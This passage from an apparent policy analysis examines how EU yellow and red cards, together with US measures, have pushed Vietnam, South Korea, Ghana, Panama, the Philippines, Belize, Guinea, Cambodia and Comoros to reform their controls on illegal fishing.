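- The national database covers all 80,003 fishing vessels of six metres or more, and about 96% of fishing licences are valid.
- Of the 27,520 vessels of 15 metres or more, 27,238 have satellite tracking devices.
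- An electronic system for documenting and tracing catches operates at 141 ports and landing sites.
- Vietnam has met 31 of the 38 recommendations that the Commission made after its fifth inspection. It is still working on five and disputes two, which it considers inconsistent with local conditions and Vietnamese law.
- Another 5,586 vessels do not meet the requirements to operate, and officials class 2,961 as high-risk.

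The Commission has not publicly confirmed that Vietnam met the 31 recommendations, and the 99% figure for vessel tracking conflicts with one from a month later. Officials told a conference on 6 November that 23,126 of 27,432 large vessels, or 84%, had tracking devices at the end of October, according to Báo Mới's *Việt Nam kiên quyết liệt thực hiện các giải pháp* (2026). The lower figure may be a misprint or reflect a different way of counting, since Báo Mới's *Gỡ 'thẻ vàng' IUU, mở đường cho kinh tế biển bền vững* (2026) says that all active vessels of this size have devices. The officials also said that Vietnam had now met 34 of the 38 recommendations.

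Even the higher figure would show only that owners have installed the equipment. A crew can switch a device off or leave it on another boat, which then appears in the data as theirs. In November 2026 the agriculture ministry was still telling provinces to punish vessels that lose their connection and owners who unlawfully pass devices to others, according to Báo Mới's *Bộ Nông nghiệp và Môi trường yêu cầu quyết liệt khắc phục*.

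### Five inspections and a delayed sixth

After issuing the card, the Commission inspected Vietnam in May 2018, November 2019, October 2022 and October 2023. A fifth inspection followed almost two and a half years later, in March 2026. Fernando Andresen Guimaraes, who led it, saw "significant and steady progress", especially in building a control system, according to Việt Nam News' *Việt Nam maintains constructive cooperation with EU in combating IUU fishing* (2026).

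His team still found several of the weaknesses that had led to the card. According to VietnamPlus, owners had not marked and registered all vessels, and officials had weak control over vessels entering and leaving port and did too little to check how much fish crews unloaded. Processing plants also did not consistently trace raw fish imported by container ship.

The inspection also found shortcomings in how Vietnam handled violations, used tracking data and kept vessels out of foreign waters, according to SGGP's *Deputy PM calls for long-term strategy for sustainable fisheries development*. Authorities must now record, investigate and resolve every tracking alert within 60 days, including those for lost connections and for crossing the permitted boundary, according to Báo Mới's *Nỗ lực gỡ 'thẻ vàng' IUU* (2026). The article also describes ending illegal fishing in foreign waters as decisive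 for lifting the card.

Vietnam has not stopped its fishing vessels from illegally entering foreign waters. Foreign authorities detained 101 Vietnamese vessels between 2024 and mid-April 2026, or nearly four a month. The government says that incursions have fallen sharply since 2017. Detentions are harder for Vietnam to understate than its own inspection results because other countries make the arrests, but the number also depends on how actively those countries patrol.

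Vietnam expected the sixth inspection in October 2026 and hoped to have the card lifted by the end of the year. The inspection does not appear to have taken place by early December. On 6 November officials were still planning direct talks with the Commission before the inspection, and in early December the southern province of Đồng Tháp was still preparing for the inspectors, according to Báo Mới's *Đồng Tháp khắc phục dứt điểm tồn tại, chống khai thác IUU*. On 4 December Báo ảnh Việt Nam's *Key Tasks to Fully Address IUU Fishing Violations* (2026) reported that the ministry was again asking coastal provinces to fix the failings the Commission had identified.

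### A fleet that is hard to control

One explanation for the delay is the size of the task. Vietnam has more than 27,000 vessels at least 15 metres long, while Thailand's whole commercial fleet had shrunk to about 10,000 by 2020. Vietnam must also rely on 22 coastal provinces and cities to enforce national rules. In July 2026 Dung blamed most of the remaining failings on inconsistent local leadership and enforcement.

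In Da Nang, a city on the central coast, some boats from other provinces escape control by fishing off the city and then anchoring near the shore without entering port or reporting to the border guards. Officials then struggle to establish who owns these boats, where they have been and how much they caught. The city has asked the ministry what legal grounds it has to act against them.

Stricter control can also cost fishers their income. The agriculture ministry attributes weak compliance partly to poor ports, limited local capacity and a lack of other livelihoods. The southern province of An Giang has found 1,690 of its 10,896 registered vessels unfit to operate, according to VietnamPlus' *An Giang*. It plans to pay for replacement tracking devices and is drafting a scheme to help owners scrap boats or change jobs.

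But size doesn't explain every delay. An Giang had entered just over 7,000 of its vessels in the electronic catch system when it began an intensive campaign, with 26 teams visiting owners at home. About 15 days later it had entered 10,849. The work was evidently feasible, and the province had not given it enough priority. But entering a vessel in a system is much easier than policing it at sea, so the delays in enforcement may have other causes.

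### A warning without a ban

A second explanation is that the threat has become less credible. The Commission has not imposed a ban in the more than eight years since its first deadline, so Vietnamese officials have good reason to think one unlikely. This lowers p, the chance that the warning becomes a ban, in the condition for reform set out earlier.

The trade that Vietnam would lose (L) is also limited. The World Bank's *A Trade-Based Analysis of the Economic Impact of Non-Compliance with Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing* (2021) estimated that a ban would cost Vietnam about $480 million a year, or roughly 6% of its seafood exports in 2017. If the government puts the chance of a ban each year at 5% (an invented figure), the expected loss is $24 million a year, and little of it would fall on the provincial officials who must enforce the rules.

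The same study found that Vietnam's seafood sales to the EU fell by about 12%, or $183 million, between 2017 and 2019. The warning may not have caused this drop, because sales of farmed seafood, which the card does not cover, fell by about 13%, slightly more than sales of wild fish. Either the card damaged the reputation of all Vietnamese seafood, or something else reduced demand. Vietnam's seafood industry as a whole has since grown under the yellow card. Its total exports reached a record $11.3 billion in 2025, although that figure covers all markets and both farmed and wild fish.

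The government has responded to the warning. In August 2026 the prime minister approved a plan with 46 tasks in response to the fifth inspection, and in October the national committee on illegal fishing, chaired by Dung, met for the 36th time. Some of this activity may have little to do with the threat. Nguyen (2024), a Vietnam specialist at ISEAS, a research institute in Singapore, argues that action against illegal fishing would also support Vietnam's efforts to protect its maritime sovereignty.

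Vietnam's delay is probably due to both the size of the task and the weakness of the threat. The large fleet helps explain why Vietnam has not finished, and the low risk of a ban may explain why An Giang left two weeks' work until the ninth year of the warning. The available evidence cannot show how much each cause matters, because either one alone would make progress slow and uneven.

### Trade and the wider partnership

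The EU may also have avoided a ban to protect its relations with Vietnam, its largest trading partner in Southeast Asia. The two have had a free trade agreement since August 2020 and have raised their relations to a "comprehensive strategic partnership". Trade between them came to nearly $74 billion in 2025, more than 150 times what the World Bank estimated a fishing ban would cost Vietnam.

Vietnamese leaders use these ties to argue for lifting the card. In March 2026 Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh told the Commission's inspectors that lifting it would strengthen cooperation with the EU. In November a deputy chairman of the National Assembly asked Spain to lobby the Commission and other EU states, and Spanish officials said they were willing to help, according to VOV's *Tây Ban Nha sẵn sàng cùng EU thúc đẩy gỡ thẻ vàng* (2026). These requests show that Vietnam thinks politics may influence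 the decision, but they don't show that the Commission has held back for political reasons.

Most of the evidence is against this explanation. The Commission had let the first deadline pass more than two years before the trade agreement took effect. It also let Thailand's deadline pass, although the EU had no trade agreement with Thailand. If good relations were the reason, the EU could have lifted Vietnam's card, which would have pleased Vietnam more than a continued warning.

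The EU also put Vietnam on its blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions in February 2026 and removed it on 9 October, according to *Vietnam Von Der EU-Steuer-Blacklist Gestrichen* (Massmann, 2026). The partnership therefore did not protect Vietnam from every EU penalty. Vietnam's removal after eight months is weak evidence that a fishing ban would work faster than a warning, because a government can change tax rules more easily than it can police tens of thousands of boats. A fishing ban might also do more political damage, since it would stop trade directly.

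### The American ban on 12 fisheries

The United States has gone further than the EU. Since 1 January 2026 it has refused imports from 12 Vietnamese fisheries under the Marine Mammal Protection Act. The Act bans imports of fish caught with methods that kill or seriously injure more marine mammals, such as dolphins, than US standards allow. This rule concerns accidental catches, so the ban can apply even to a vessel with a valid licence and a working tracking device.

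Under a 2016 rule, a country that wants to sell fish to the United States must show that its fisheries protect marine mammals about as effectively as American fisheries do. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency responsible for marine fisheries, assesses each fishery separately. In 2025 it refused to approve 240 fisheries in 46 countries, including the 12 in Vietnam.

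The American procedure differs from the EU's in three ways that affect the threat. First, the exporting country has to prove that its fishery meets the American standard, whereas in the EU the Commission has to give evidence that a country has failed. Second, the American ban applies to particular fisheries, so Vietnam can still sell fish from those that NOAA approved, while a red card normally covers the catch of every vessel under the country's flag. Third, the American ban had a fixed starting date, which NOAA could not keep postponing.

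NOAA had postponed the ban several times from its original start date in 2022. Environmental groups sued, and in a January 2025 settlement the US government agreed to decide on all the fisheries by September and start the ban on 1 January 2026. The EU's Regulation sets no comparable deadline for campaigners to enforce.

Vietnam first responded in September 2025, when its trade minister wrote to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking him to reconsider and warning of the harm to fishers and workers. A country can also reapply with new evidence, and the ban on a fishery ends if NOAA approves the new application.

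Vietnam's total seafood exports still rose by about 12% in the first ten months of 2026, its exporters' association estimates. Most of these exports are farmed, so the increase does not show whether the 12 fisheries lost sales or found other buyers.

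## South Korea and Ghana, warned on the same day in 2013

On 26 November 2013 the Commission issued yellow cards to South Korea and Ghana in a single decision. It lifted South Korea's card on 21 April 2015 and Ghana's on 1 October 2015, after both governments had adopted new fisheries rules. Ghana then failed to enforce its rules, and the Commission warned it a second time in June 2021. South Korea has not received a second card, although in 2019 the United States named it again over illegal fishing.

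### South Korea's distant-water fleet

South Korea's distant-water fleet of about 300 vessels fished on the high seas and in the waters of other countries, including West African states. The European Commission's *Decyzja Komisji z dnia 26 listopada 2013 r* (2013), the Polish text of the decision, sets out its complaints about the fleet. In 2011 and 2012, 19 Korean vessels committed serious offences. They fished without valid licences or in closed areas, hid their markings and obstructed inspectors. They also used forged or invalid documents to get catch certificates from the Korean authorities, so that their fish could enter the EU as legal. The Commission also had evidence of four years of illegal transfers of fish between ships along the West African coast.

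The Korean authorities often did nothing about such offences, even when they had the relevant information. In some cases they opened no proceedings or failed to collect the penalties they had imposed. When Commission officials visited in July 2011, South Korea had no separate fleet monitoring centre, and staff could not confirm whether a vessel was in a particular area or had permission to fish there. The agency that validated catch certificates could not check them against vessel positions or logbooks.

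South Korea had already ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the Fish Stocks Agreement, and it belonged to nine regional organisations. So the EU was pressing it to enforce rules it had already accepted, rather than persuading an outsider to join an agreement. Before issuing the card, the Commission visited South Korea twice and held nine meetings with Korean officials in Brussels.

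### New penalties and a monitoring centre

South Korea's main law on this fleet is the Distant Water Fisheries Development Act. Its amendments include those of July 2013, March 2014 and January 2015, according to FAO's English text of the law, *Distant Water Fisheries Development Act* (2015). The January 2015 version took effect that July. It allowed the authorities to confiscate illegal catches and gave them more power over Korean nationals who fished illegally abroad, according to World Fishing. Offenders faced up to five years in prison or a fine of at least 500 million won (about $450,000), Lee Jae-min wrote in the Korea Herald. For comparison, the owner of the Premier, a Korean tuna vessel, paid $2 million to settle charges of illegal fishing after a dispute in southeast Africa in 2013, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *EU Grants Extra Time for Countries to Clean Up Illegal Fishing*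 (2014).

From March 2014 South Korea required every distant-water vessel to carry satellite tracking, and a new Fisheries Monitoring Centre followed the fleet around the clock, according to the country's report to the CCSBT, the commission that manages southern bluefin tuna. The government also hired staff to validate catch certificates and barred its vessels from fishing in waters that the coastal state was known to regulate poorly, according to IUU Watch's *EU Regulation to combat illegal fishing* (2015), a case study by four conservation groups. The ban was unusual because it applied even where the coastal state would have let Korean vessels fish.

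The Commission extended South Korea's deadline by six months in July 2014 and lifted the card in April 2015. Linnéa Engström, fisheries spokesperson for the Greens in the European Parliament, called the lifting premature. She said that critics considered the new legislation cosmetic, and that the Commission seemed to care more about good trade relations with South Korea than about illegal fishing. She offered no direct evidence of that motive, and the tracking system and monitoring centre were real changes. But her doubts about the law proved partly justified two years later.

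### Pressure from two markets

The United States had named South Korea over illegal fishing in January 2013, ten months before the EU's card. Under the procedure described in NOAA Fisheries' *NOAA Engagement With Nations and Entities Under the Moratorium Protection Act*, NOAA reports to Congress every two years on countries whose vessels fish illegally, then consults their governments. In its next report, it certifies whether each government has dealt with the problem. If a government has not, the United States denies its vessels access to American ports and may restrict imports of its fish.

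NOAA complained that South Korea's penalties were too weak to deter vessels from breaking the rules of CCAMLR, the body that manages fishing in Antarctic waters. The European Commission also complained of weak penalties and used the American report as one of its sources. The same reforms could therefore satisfy both, and both cleared South Korea in early 2015. Lee credited their "joint push" and wrote that import restrictions and port bans together would have been an unbearable penalty.

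The timing gives this view some support. South Korea amended its law in July 2013, six months after the American report and four months before the yellow card. But the Commission had been pressing South Korea since 2011, so the amendment may have been a response to either the United States or the Commission.

Other countries provide a better test. NOAA named ten countries in 2013, including Ghana and Panama, and in 2015 it cleared all ten over illegal fishing. It did not name the Philippines, which the EU gave a yellow card in June 2014. The dates of the EU cards come from a European Commission table.

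| Country | Named by the US in 2013 | First EU card | Card lifted | Time under first card | Second EU card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | 26 November 2013 | 21 April 2015 | 17 months | None |
| Ghana | Yes | 26 November 2013 | 1 October 2015 | 22 months | June 2021 |
| Panama | Yes | November 2012 | October 2014 | 23 months | December 2019 |
| Philippines | No | June 2014 | April 2015 | 10 months | None |

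The Philippines cleared its card fastest, without having been on the American list. Two of the three countries that faced pressure from both the EU and the United States later received second cards. Countries could therefore clear a card quickly without joint pressure, and joint pressure did not guarantee lasting reform. It may still have mattered to South Korea, which risked losing two markets instead of one. NOAA's two-year cycle also gave South Korea a date by which it would be judged, while the Commission could keep extending its deadlines.

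Lee also argued that unilateral import bans would probably conflict with trade agreements, and that the broad consensus against illegal fishing had drawn attention away from this problem. Neither sender imposed a ban on South Korea, so its case did not test the argument.

### The gap in South Korea's law

In 2017 two Korean vessels broke CCAMLR's rules by setting their lines too close to the closing time of an Antarctic fishery. The government ordered them to leave and suspended one vessel's licence for two months, but it did not fine the owners or seize the fish. The law provided only for criminal penalties, which the authorities chose not to pursue. The heavy penalties of 2015 therefore had no effect in this case, and the owners could sell the illegal catch, according to The Maritime Executive's *NOAA Reports on IUU Fishing*.

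NOAA named South Korea again in September 2019. On the same day, the US Trade Representative requested consultations under the environmental chapter of the two countries' free trade agreement, the first such request under that agreement. Officials met in Seoul in October, and within weeks South Korea amended the law so that the authorities could penalise owners without a criminal case. The amendment was already before parliament when NOAA published its report, so American pressure probably affected its timing more than its content. Joo's *Up to 8 Times the Value of Seafood as Penalty* reports that from November 2020 owners faced fines of up to eight times the value of the catch.

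Campaign groups welcomed the change but objected to the new head of the agency that certifies seafood as legal. He had been responsible for overseas fisheries during the Antarctic case, according to The Maritime Executive's *South Korea’s Fisheries Laws Improve* (2019).

NOAA cleared South Korea in 2021 and has not named it over illegal fishing since. The latest list, in NOAA Fisheries' *Report on IUU Fishing, Bycatch, and Shark Catch*, covers conduct from 2022 to 2024. South Korea's reform has therefore lasted, although completing it took a second round of outside pressure. The EU had signed a joint statement against illegal fishing with South Korea in October 2018, and it did not issue a new card over the Antarctic case.

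### Ghana's first removal

The EU lifted Ghana's first card because of new legislation and a fisheries management plan, according to FiskerForum's *Ghana gets second EU yellow card*. Ghana also adopted a national plan against IUU fishing in May 2014. NOAA had named Ghana for failing to manage its vessels according to the Atlantic tuna commission's rules. In response, the government stopped registering new vessels, audited its larger ones and revoked the licences of those that did not comply. It also put observers on two vessels at the centre of a dispute over transfers of fish at sea.

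The Commission was satisfied with these measures. Karmenu Vella, the EU commissioner for fisheries, said the decision showed "the extraordinary potential of the EU market" to bring important countries into the fight against illegal fishing, according to Stop Illegal Fishing's *EU issues ‘green card’ to Ghana on fisheries management* (2015). SeafoodSource's *EU Commissioner* reported that he later held Ghana up as an example to other countries.

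Ghana also joined the Fish Stocks Agreement in 2017 and was a party to the Port State Measures Agreement by the time of the second card. If the EU had measured success by treaties joined, Ghana would have looked successful while its enforcement was failing.

### Frozen fish in canoes

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 2 June 2021 notifying the Republic of Ghana* (2021) describes an illegal practice known in Ghana as saiko. Industrial trawlers caught large numbers of young sardinella and other small fish, in breach of Ghanaian law. They froze the fish in blocks and passed them at sea to specially adapted canoes, which landed them for sale to local communities. Ghana had banned such transfers in 2010 and required industrial vessels to land their catch at approved ports, but using canoes let the trawlers avoid inspection of this fish at those ports.

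EU officials saw the result at the port of Elmina in October 2020, when a large canoe with no fishing gear or freezer was unloading frozen slabs of fish, each about 60 centimetres long. The officials bought two slabs, which contained 705 fish. About 60% were commercially important species, and all of those were below the legal minimum size. The officials could not tell from two slabs how much fish the trawlers transferred, but Ghana's government had acknowledged the practice and said in its 2020 budget statement that it would ban the vessels involved. It had required every industrial trawler to carry an observer since March 2018, but the transfers had continued.

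Ghana was also making little use of its satellite tracking. A World Bank mission noted in 2017 that the authorities were generally reluctant to use the data. EU officials who visited the monitoring centre in October 2020 found it inactive, and the national inspection plan covered only 2015 and 2016. Some certificates in a sample of Ghana's 2019 catch certificates had catch dates after the vessel's fishing licence had expired.

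The Commission also questioned whether Ghanaians really owned the trawlers. Under Ghana's Fisheries Act of 2002, Ghanaians must own or control industrial vessels registered as local. If a company owns the vessel, the people who ultimately benefit from its shares must also be Ghanaian. The Commission found "indications" that the trawler sector did not meet this requirement, which would mean foreign owners were operating through Ghanaian companies. It did not say how many trawlers this involved.

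### Why the second card came in 2021

The Commission had continued to monitor Ghana after lifting the first card. In March 2016 the two sides set up a working group, which had met four times by the end of 2019. EU officials based in Ghana made three field visits in 2019 and 2020, which gave the Commission direct evidence of the transfers.

Ghana's answers were also becoming slower and less reliable. In March 2020 its officials said three vessels, Yu Feng 1, 3 and 4, were waiting for registration. Public databases showed that Ghana had registered them in October 2019, and officials confirmed this only after the Commission sent them the data. The two sides had agreed in 2018 to quarterly video conferences, but after the one in January 2019 the Commission could not arrange another discussion until November. When the Commission issued the card, it was still waiting for answers to enforcement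 questions it had repeated in August 2020.

Ghana's second card has lasted much longer than its first. In October 2025, Ghana's fisheries minister, Emelia Arthur, asked the EU to lift it, according to *Fisheries Minister appeals to EU to lift IUU yellow card on Ghana* (Sawer, 2025). The card was still in force about five years after the EU issued it, according to *Fisheries sector fears protracted validity of EU yellow card* (Etefe).

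Ghana has responded with another fisheries law. Parliament considered a Fisheries and Aquaculture Bill of more than 160 clauses, according to Food Business MEA's *Ghana risks losing access to EU fish market over unsanitary fishing practices*. Godfred Seidu Jasaw, who chaired the parliamentary committee, said the draft addressed many of the EU's concerns and warned that Ghana would face a red card if the problems remained in 2026. But the Commission lifted an earlier card partly because of new legislation, so it has good reason to wait for evidence of enforcement this time.

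There is some evidence of that. In April 2025 the ministry suspended the licences of four trawlers for a year over repeated illegal fishing, according to Adom Online's *Ghana lifts ban on four Chinese trawlers after illegal fishing sanctions* (2026). That is a heavier penalty than the two-month suspension South Korea imposed in 2017, but the owners got all four licences back when the year ended. Ghana has also joined the Fisheries Transparency Initiative (FiTI), which sets standards for publishing information about fisheries. Ghana's first report is due by August 2027, according to Maritimafrica's *Ghana achieves FiTI Implementing Country status*.

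### Panama and the Philippines

Before Panama's second EU card, NOAA had named it in 2009, 2011 and 2013 and cleared it each time. Panama passed new laws after the first naming and collected $500,000 in fines after the second. Until June 2013, owners could avoid fines by cancelling their vessels' registration. Panama then required them to pay any outstanding fines or post a $1 million bond before leaving the register.

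These measures were useful, but most dealt with particular offences or a particular loophole. The EU lifted Panama's first card in 2014. The Commission later found that Panama had reduced its efforts, according to the European Court of Auditors, and issued a second card in December 2019. The Commission's table of cards shows no date for the second card's removal.

The Philippines made broader changes in only ten months. It amended its Fisheries Code, ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement and set up a monitoring centre in Manila, IUU Watch found. More than 200 of its vessels in waters managed by regional organisations came under real-time satellite tracking. Gloria Estenzo Ramos of Oceana, a conservation group, said the card had pushed the government to amend the code, according to Saving Seafood. The Philippines has not received a second card, but this is weaker evidence of lasting reform than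 South Korea's record, which includes a known failure and its correction.

### What made reform last

South Korea and Ghana differed partly in administrative capacity. South Korea staffed a centre that followed its vessels around the clock, while Ghana's centre was inactive when EU officials visited. But Ghana's authorities were reluctant to use the tracking data they already had, so a lack of equipment was not the main problem. Outside assistance that pays for more staff cannot make a government act on what they find.

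Ownership affects whether penalties reach the people who profit. South Korea dealt mostly with its own fishing industry, which it could fine or prosecute under its own law. If foreign owners control Ghana's trawlers through local companies, a fine may fall on a company with few assets while the owner keeps the profit. But domestic ownership does not guarantee lasting reform, as Thai boat owners later persuaded their parliament to loosen the rules.

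Ghana's case also shows that a ban can miss the people who break the rules. Saiko fish was sold within Ghana, so a ban on exports to the EU would not have stopped that trade. Exporters would have borne much of the loss (L in the condition for reform), and trawler operators much of the cost of enforcement (C). The government could protect its exporters only by acting against the trawler operators.

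Continued monitoring helped the EU and the United States find problems but did not prevent them. The EU held meetings with Ghana for years while the transfers continued, and it issued a second warning more than five and a half years after removing the first card. A government that gets no new card after such meetings may conclude that the risk of a ban is small. The United States named South Korea two years after the Antarctic offences, and South Korea changed its law within about two months.

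The EU and the United States also each acted on a relapse that the other did not act on. The United States named South Korea in 2019 when the EU did not, and the EU warned Ghana in 2021, although NOAA has not named Ghana over illegal fishing since 2013. NOAA's 2026 report lists Ghana only for its rules on shark catches. One reason may be that the United States mostly names countries over breaches of regional organisations' rules, while saiko takes place in Ghana's own waters. Having two senders with different criteria may therefore help more with detecting relapse than with speeding up the first reform.

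## Belize, Guinea and Cambodia, banned together in 2014

In November 2012 the Commission gave yellow cards to Belize, Guinea, Cambodia, Fiji, Panama, Sri Lanka, Togo and Vanuatu. It considered that the last five had since made significant progress, but on 26 November 2013, the day it warned South Korea and Ghana, it gave red cards to Belize, Guinea and Cambodia. On 24 March 2014 the Council made those three the first countries on its list. Maria Damanaki, then the EU's fisheries commissioner, called the decisions "historic", according to AFP's *EU slaps seafood trade ban on Belize, Cambodia, Guinea* (2014).

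A government under a warning can gamble that the ban will never come, as Vietnam's may have done. Once the EU has imposed the ban, p, the probability of a ban in the condition for reform, is no longer in doubt. If the government still does not reform, either the ban does it little harm or reform would do it more. It can reconsider at any time, because talks continue after a red card, as Popescu and Chahri (2017) explain in a briefing for the European Parliament. The EU took Belize off the list in December 2014 and Guinea in October 2016. Cambodia is still on it, according to FAO's database of laws.

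### Belize gives up control by a private registry

Belize, a small Central American state, offered a flag of convenience. A private company ran its ship registry, and a business that earns its money by registering ships has little reason to turn shipowners away. A Panamanian law firm and a firm in the British Virgin Islands, in which a British-Belizean businessman held 77%, owned the company. The registry's controls were lax, according to EJF, Oceana, The Nature Conservancy, Pew and WWF.

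Soon after the yellow card, around June 2013, the government moved the registry from the company to the Ministry of Finance. It also replaced its 2003 high-seas fishing law with the High Seas Fishing Act, 2013, which made satellite tracking compulsory and required better vessel records. A new agency, the Belize High Seas Fisheries Unit, enforces the Act.

When Belizean media asked the prime minister about the card, he said the government had long been ready to give up the registry "in order to ensure the continued ability to export". He put exporters' sales (L) ahead of the income from registration (part of C). The choice may have been easier because some of the registry's profits had gone to private owners.

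The five conservation groups call the takeover "clearly attributable" to the carding scheme. The prime minister's remark supports this, but the government may have had other reasons. The local press reported that it took control of the country's register of international business companies at the same time, which the fishing card does not explain.

The Commission issued the red card even though the new Act and the takeover were already in place. In the year after the warning, the number of Belizean vessels on regional organisations' blacklists had risen from six to eight, and Belize was still not meeting its reporting obligations. In 2014 the government added the detail the Act needed, through regulations that set fines of $50,000 to $3 million for serious violations and $10,000 to $1 million for minor ones, and others that covered monitoring and inspection. When the EU lifted the ban, it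 cited the monitoring scheme, the deterrent penalties and a new system for registering vessels. The warning therefore seems to have produced the main reforms, and the ban probably made Belize finish them.

Belize's high-seas fishing fleet shrank from 96 vessels in 2013 to 21 in 2020, according to people the conservation groups interviewed. Much of the drop came quickly, as owners moved their vessels to other flags. The groups take this as a sign that the flag had become less attractive to unscrupulous owners. But the fleet may have been shrinking long before the card, since an older count found 241 to 443 large vessels under the flag from 1999 to 2005. Vessels that left for other flags may also still fish illegally.

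Other evidence suggests that control of the remaining vessels improved. Regional organisations have added no Belizean vessels to their blacklists since the card. ICCAT, the Atlantic tuna commission, noted no failings by Belize in 2016 and 2017, but noted some again in 2018 and 2019. In June 2018 Belize removed its flag from the Damanzaihao, the world's largest fish factory ship, which Peru was investigating for illegal fishing. Removing the flag was a heavy penalty, but the ship had got onto the reformed register despite a record of illegal fishing, which its owners had not disclosed to Belize. The groups found no complete data on the fines Belize has imposed under the 2014 rules.

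In 2015 and 2016 Belize also left the regional fisheries organisations for the western and central Pacific, the Indian Ocean and the South Pacific, but it stayed in the two nearest to it. The conservation groups think this let a small administration concentrate on waters where it could control its vessels, which is reasonable for a country with about 20 vessels. Still, if the aim had been to keep countries in international agreements, these departures would have counted as a failure.

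### Guinea improves enforcement in its own waters

Guinea's main problem was illegal fishing off its coast. An aerial survey in 2001 found that 60% of the 2,313 vessels spotted in its waters were committing offences, and a 2005 estimate put the country's losses from illegal fishing at $105 million a year. In 2012 the Commission criticised Guinea for, among other things, weak penalties and poor enforcement of its own laws. A year later it issued the red card because Guinea had not fully carried out the action plan.

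Guinea made most of its legal changes after the ban, whereas Belize had passed its main law before it. In 2014 and 2015 Guinea's government issued four decrees that set up aerial patrols, required satellite tracking devices on fishing vessels, regulated landings and transfers of fish between ships, and fixed penalties for a wide range of offences. It rewrote its fisheries law in 2015 and joined the Port State Measures Agreement in 2016, the year the EU lifted the ban.

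Before these changes, foreign vessels often got the lowest fine the law allowed. For forging documents or vessel markings, the average fine was $30,000 in Guinea and $302,000 in neighbouring Sierra Leone. In 2018 Guinea imposed a €500,000 fine on the Chinese-owned Mengxin 18 for fishing without a valid licence. Another Chinese-owned vessel, the Lian Run 48, paid €40,000 for using illegal gear, after its fine was reduced from €50,000. Two cases are too few to show what offenders typically pay, and the government's public list of offences and fines was out of date when the conservation groups checked it.

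Evidence on patrols and inspections is broader, though the patrol figures conflict. The groups report 123 days of sea patrols in 2018 and 180 in 2019, below the 220 days a year recommended to deter illegal fishing. SeafoodSource cites World Bank figures of 232 days in 2016 and 696 in 2019. Both sets show an increase, and the World Bank's may be higher because it counted each patrol boat's days separately or included patrols closer to shore. The World Bank also found that the share of vessels inspected rose from 51% in 2016 to more than 90% in 2020.

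The ban does not explain all of these improvements, since several began more than a year after Guinea left the list. Guinea installed two coastal radar stations in December 2017 under a military agreement with France, and began joint surveillance with the European Fisheries Control Agency in 2018. Guinea kept up enforcement after it left the list, while the Commission found that Ghana's efforts had slackened after its first yellow card was lifted. The help Guinea received from France and the EU agency may be one reason for the difference.

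Guinea did much worse on its duties to regional organisations. ICCAT recorded failings in Guinea's reports, conservation measures and catch limits every year from 2009 to 2019. The last catch records Guinea had sent to ICCAT dated from 2014. Guinea left the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission in 2016. It had not recently fished in the commission's area, and a year earlier it had owed $143,308 in unpaid contributions.

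Guinea's own interests could explain the difference. Patrols protect fish for Guinea's fishers and licence holders and bring in fines, which offsets part of the cost of reform. Catch reports to ICCAT mainly benefit other countries. If this explanation is right, a ban works best when it pushes a government to do something that already serves its interests.

### Cambodia had almost no trade to lose

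Cambodia was not selling fish to the EU, so it lost very little from the ban. In October 2025, more than 11 years after the ban, the government said it was preparing to export fishery products to Europe for the first time (The Star, *Capfish lays groundwork for Cambodia's first-ever fish exports to EU*, 2025). Cambodian companies must first pass a food-safety audit by the Commission's health department, planned for 2026 (Sakshi Post, *Cambodia strengthens food control system to boost fish trade, market access*, 2025). Until they do, they cannot sell fish to the EU even if the Council lifts the ban.

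Fishing matters to Cambodia's economy. According to the agriculture minister's figures, the farm sector produced 16.7% of national income in 2024, and fishing made up about 20% of that, or about 3.3% of the economy. But an EU threat to block fish imports has little effect when the fish is sold at home or to other countries.

The EU has meanwhile been helping Cambodia prepare to export. Since 2019 it has funded a €112 million programme for Cambodian fisheries, which INFOFISH's *Cambodia* describes as the EU's most important programme ever for a partner country's fisheries sector. The programme set up food controls, under which 22 companies have earned a national quality seal. If Cambodian companies start to plan on European sales, the ban will begin to cost them revenue. The effect may be small, because farmed and freshwater fish need no catch certificate and could enter the EU despite the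 ban.

Cambodia passed a new Fisheries Law in June 2025, but much of the detail was still missing in February 2026. *Combating IUU fishing in Cambodia* (Kao and Sen, 2026), presented at a regional workshop that month, lists 13 sets of rules that the law requires. Officials had drafted 11 of them at least in part, including those on vessel tracking and penalties, and had not started the other two. Kao and Sen, who work for Cambodia's Fisheries Administration, reported that the country had registered 3,826 vessels, licensed 1,633 and fitted 1,515 with tracking devices. They acknowledged that Cambodia could not monitor its waters in real time and that few people knew or applied the new law.

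Cambodia has moved faster on treaties. Its officials say it has ratified the Fish Stocks Agreement and the Port State Measures Agreement (Chhoun, Chin and Sen, 2026, *Combating IUU Fishing Efforts*), and it joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in January 2026. These steps have not been enough to get it off the EU's list. In February 2026, Mongabay's *Cambodia's canal mega project threatens coastal communities and marine life* still described illegal fishing off the coast as rampant.

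The ban may have contributed to these steps, but it is unlikely to have been the main cause because they came so long after it. EU aid and the prospect of a new export market came much closer in time to the new law. The ban also gave Cambodia a reason to work with the EU on fisheries, so its effects are hard to separate from those of the aid.

### Comoros and the limits of the pattern

The cases of Belize, Guinea and Cambodia suggest that countries reform if they have something to lose, and not otherwise. Comoros, which received a yellow card in 2015 and a red card in 2017, does not fit this pattern well.

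| Country | Red card | Left the list | What it stood to lose under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belize | November 2013 | December 2014 | Seafood exports and registry income |
| Guinea | November 2013 | October 2016 | Fish exports and payments from EU vessels |
| Cambodia | November 2013 | Still listed | Almost no existing trade with the EU |
| Comoros | 2017 | Still listed | Payments from EU vessels and registry income |

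Comoros has large, tuna-rich waters, and a 2006 agreement gave EU vessels access to them. Governments usually receive payments under such agreements. Comoros also had an open registry, which it had handed over to several representatives around the world, according to the European Court of Auditors. It therefore risked losing income from both fishing access and vessel registration, but it has been under a red card for more than nine years.

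One reason may be that reform would be unusually expensive. The Comorian authorities did not know where their vessels were outside national waters, what they caught or where they landed it. Their law did not define IUU fishing or set penalties for it. Belize could take over one company's registry at home, while Comoros had to regain control from agents in several countries and build a control system almost from scratch.

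The loss may also have shrunk once the ban began. A government with good tuna grounds can sell access to other fleets when European vessels leave. Guinea may have had the same option, since Chinese- and Korean-owned vessels have also fished in its waters. It is unclear how much either country earned from European vessels before the ban, or how much of that income it replaced.

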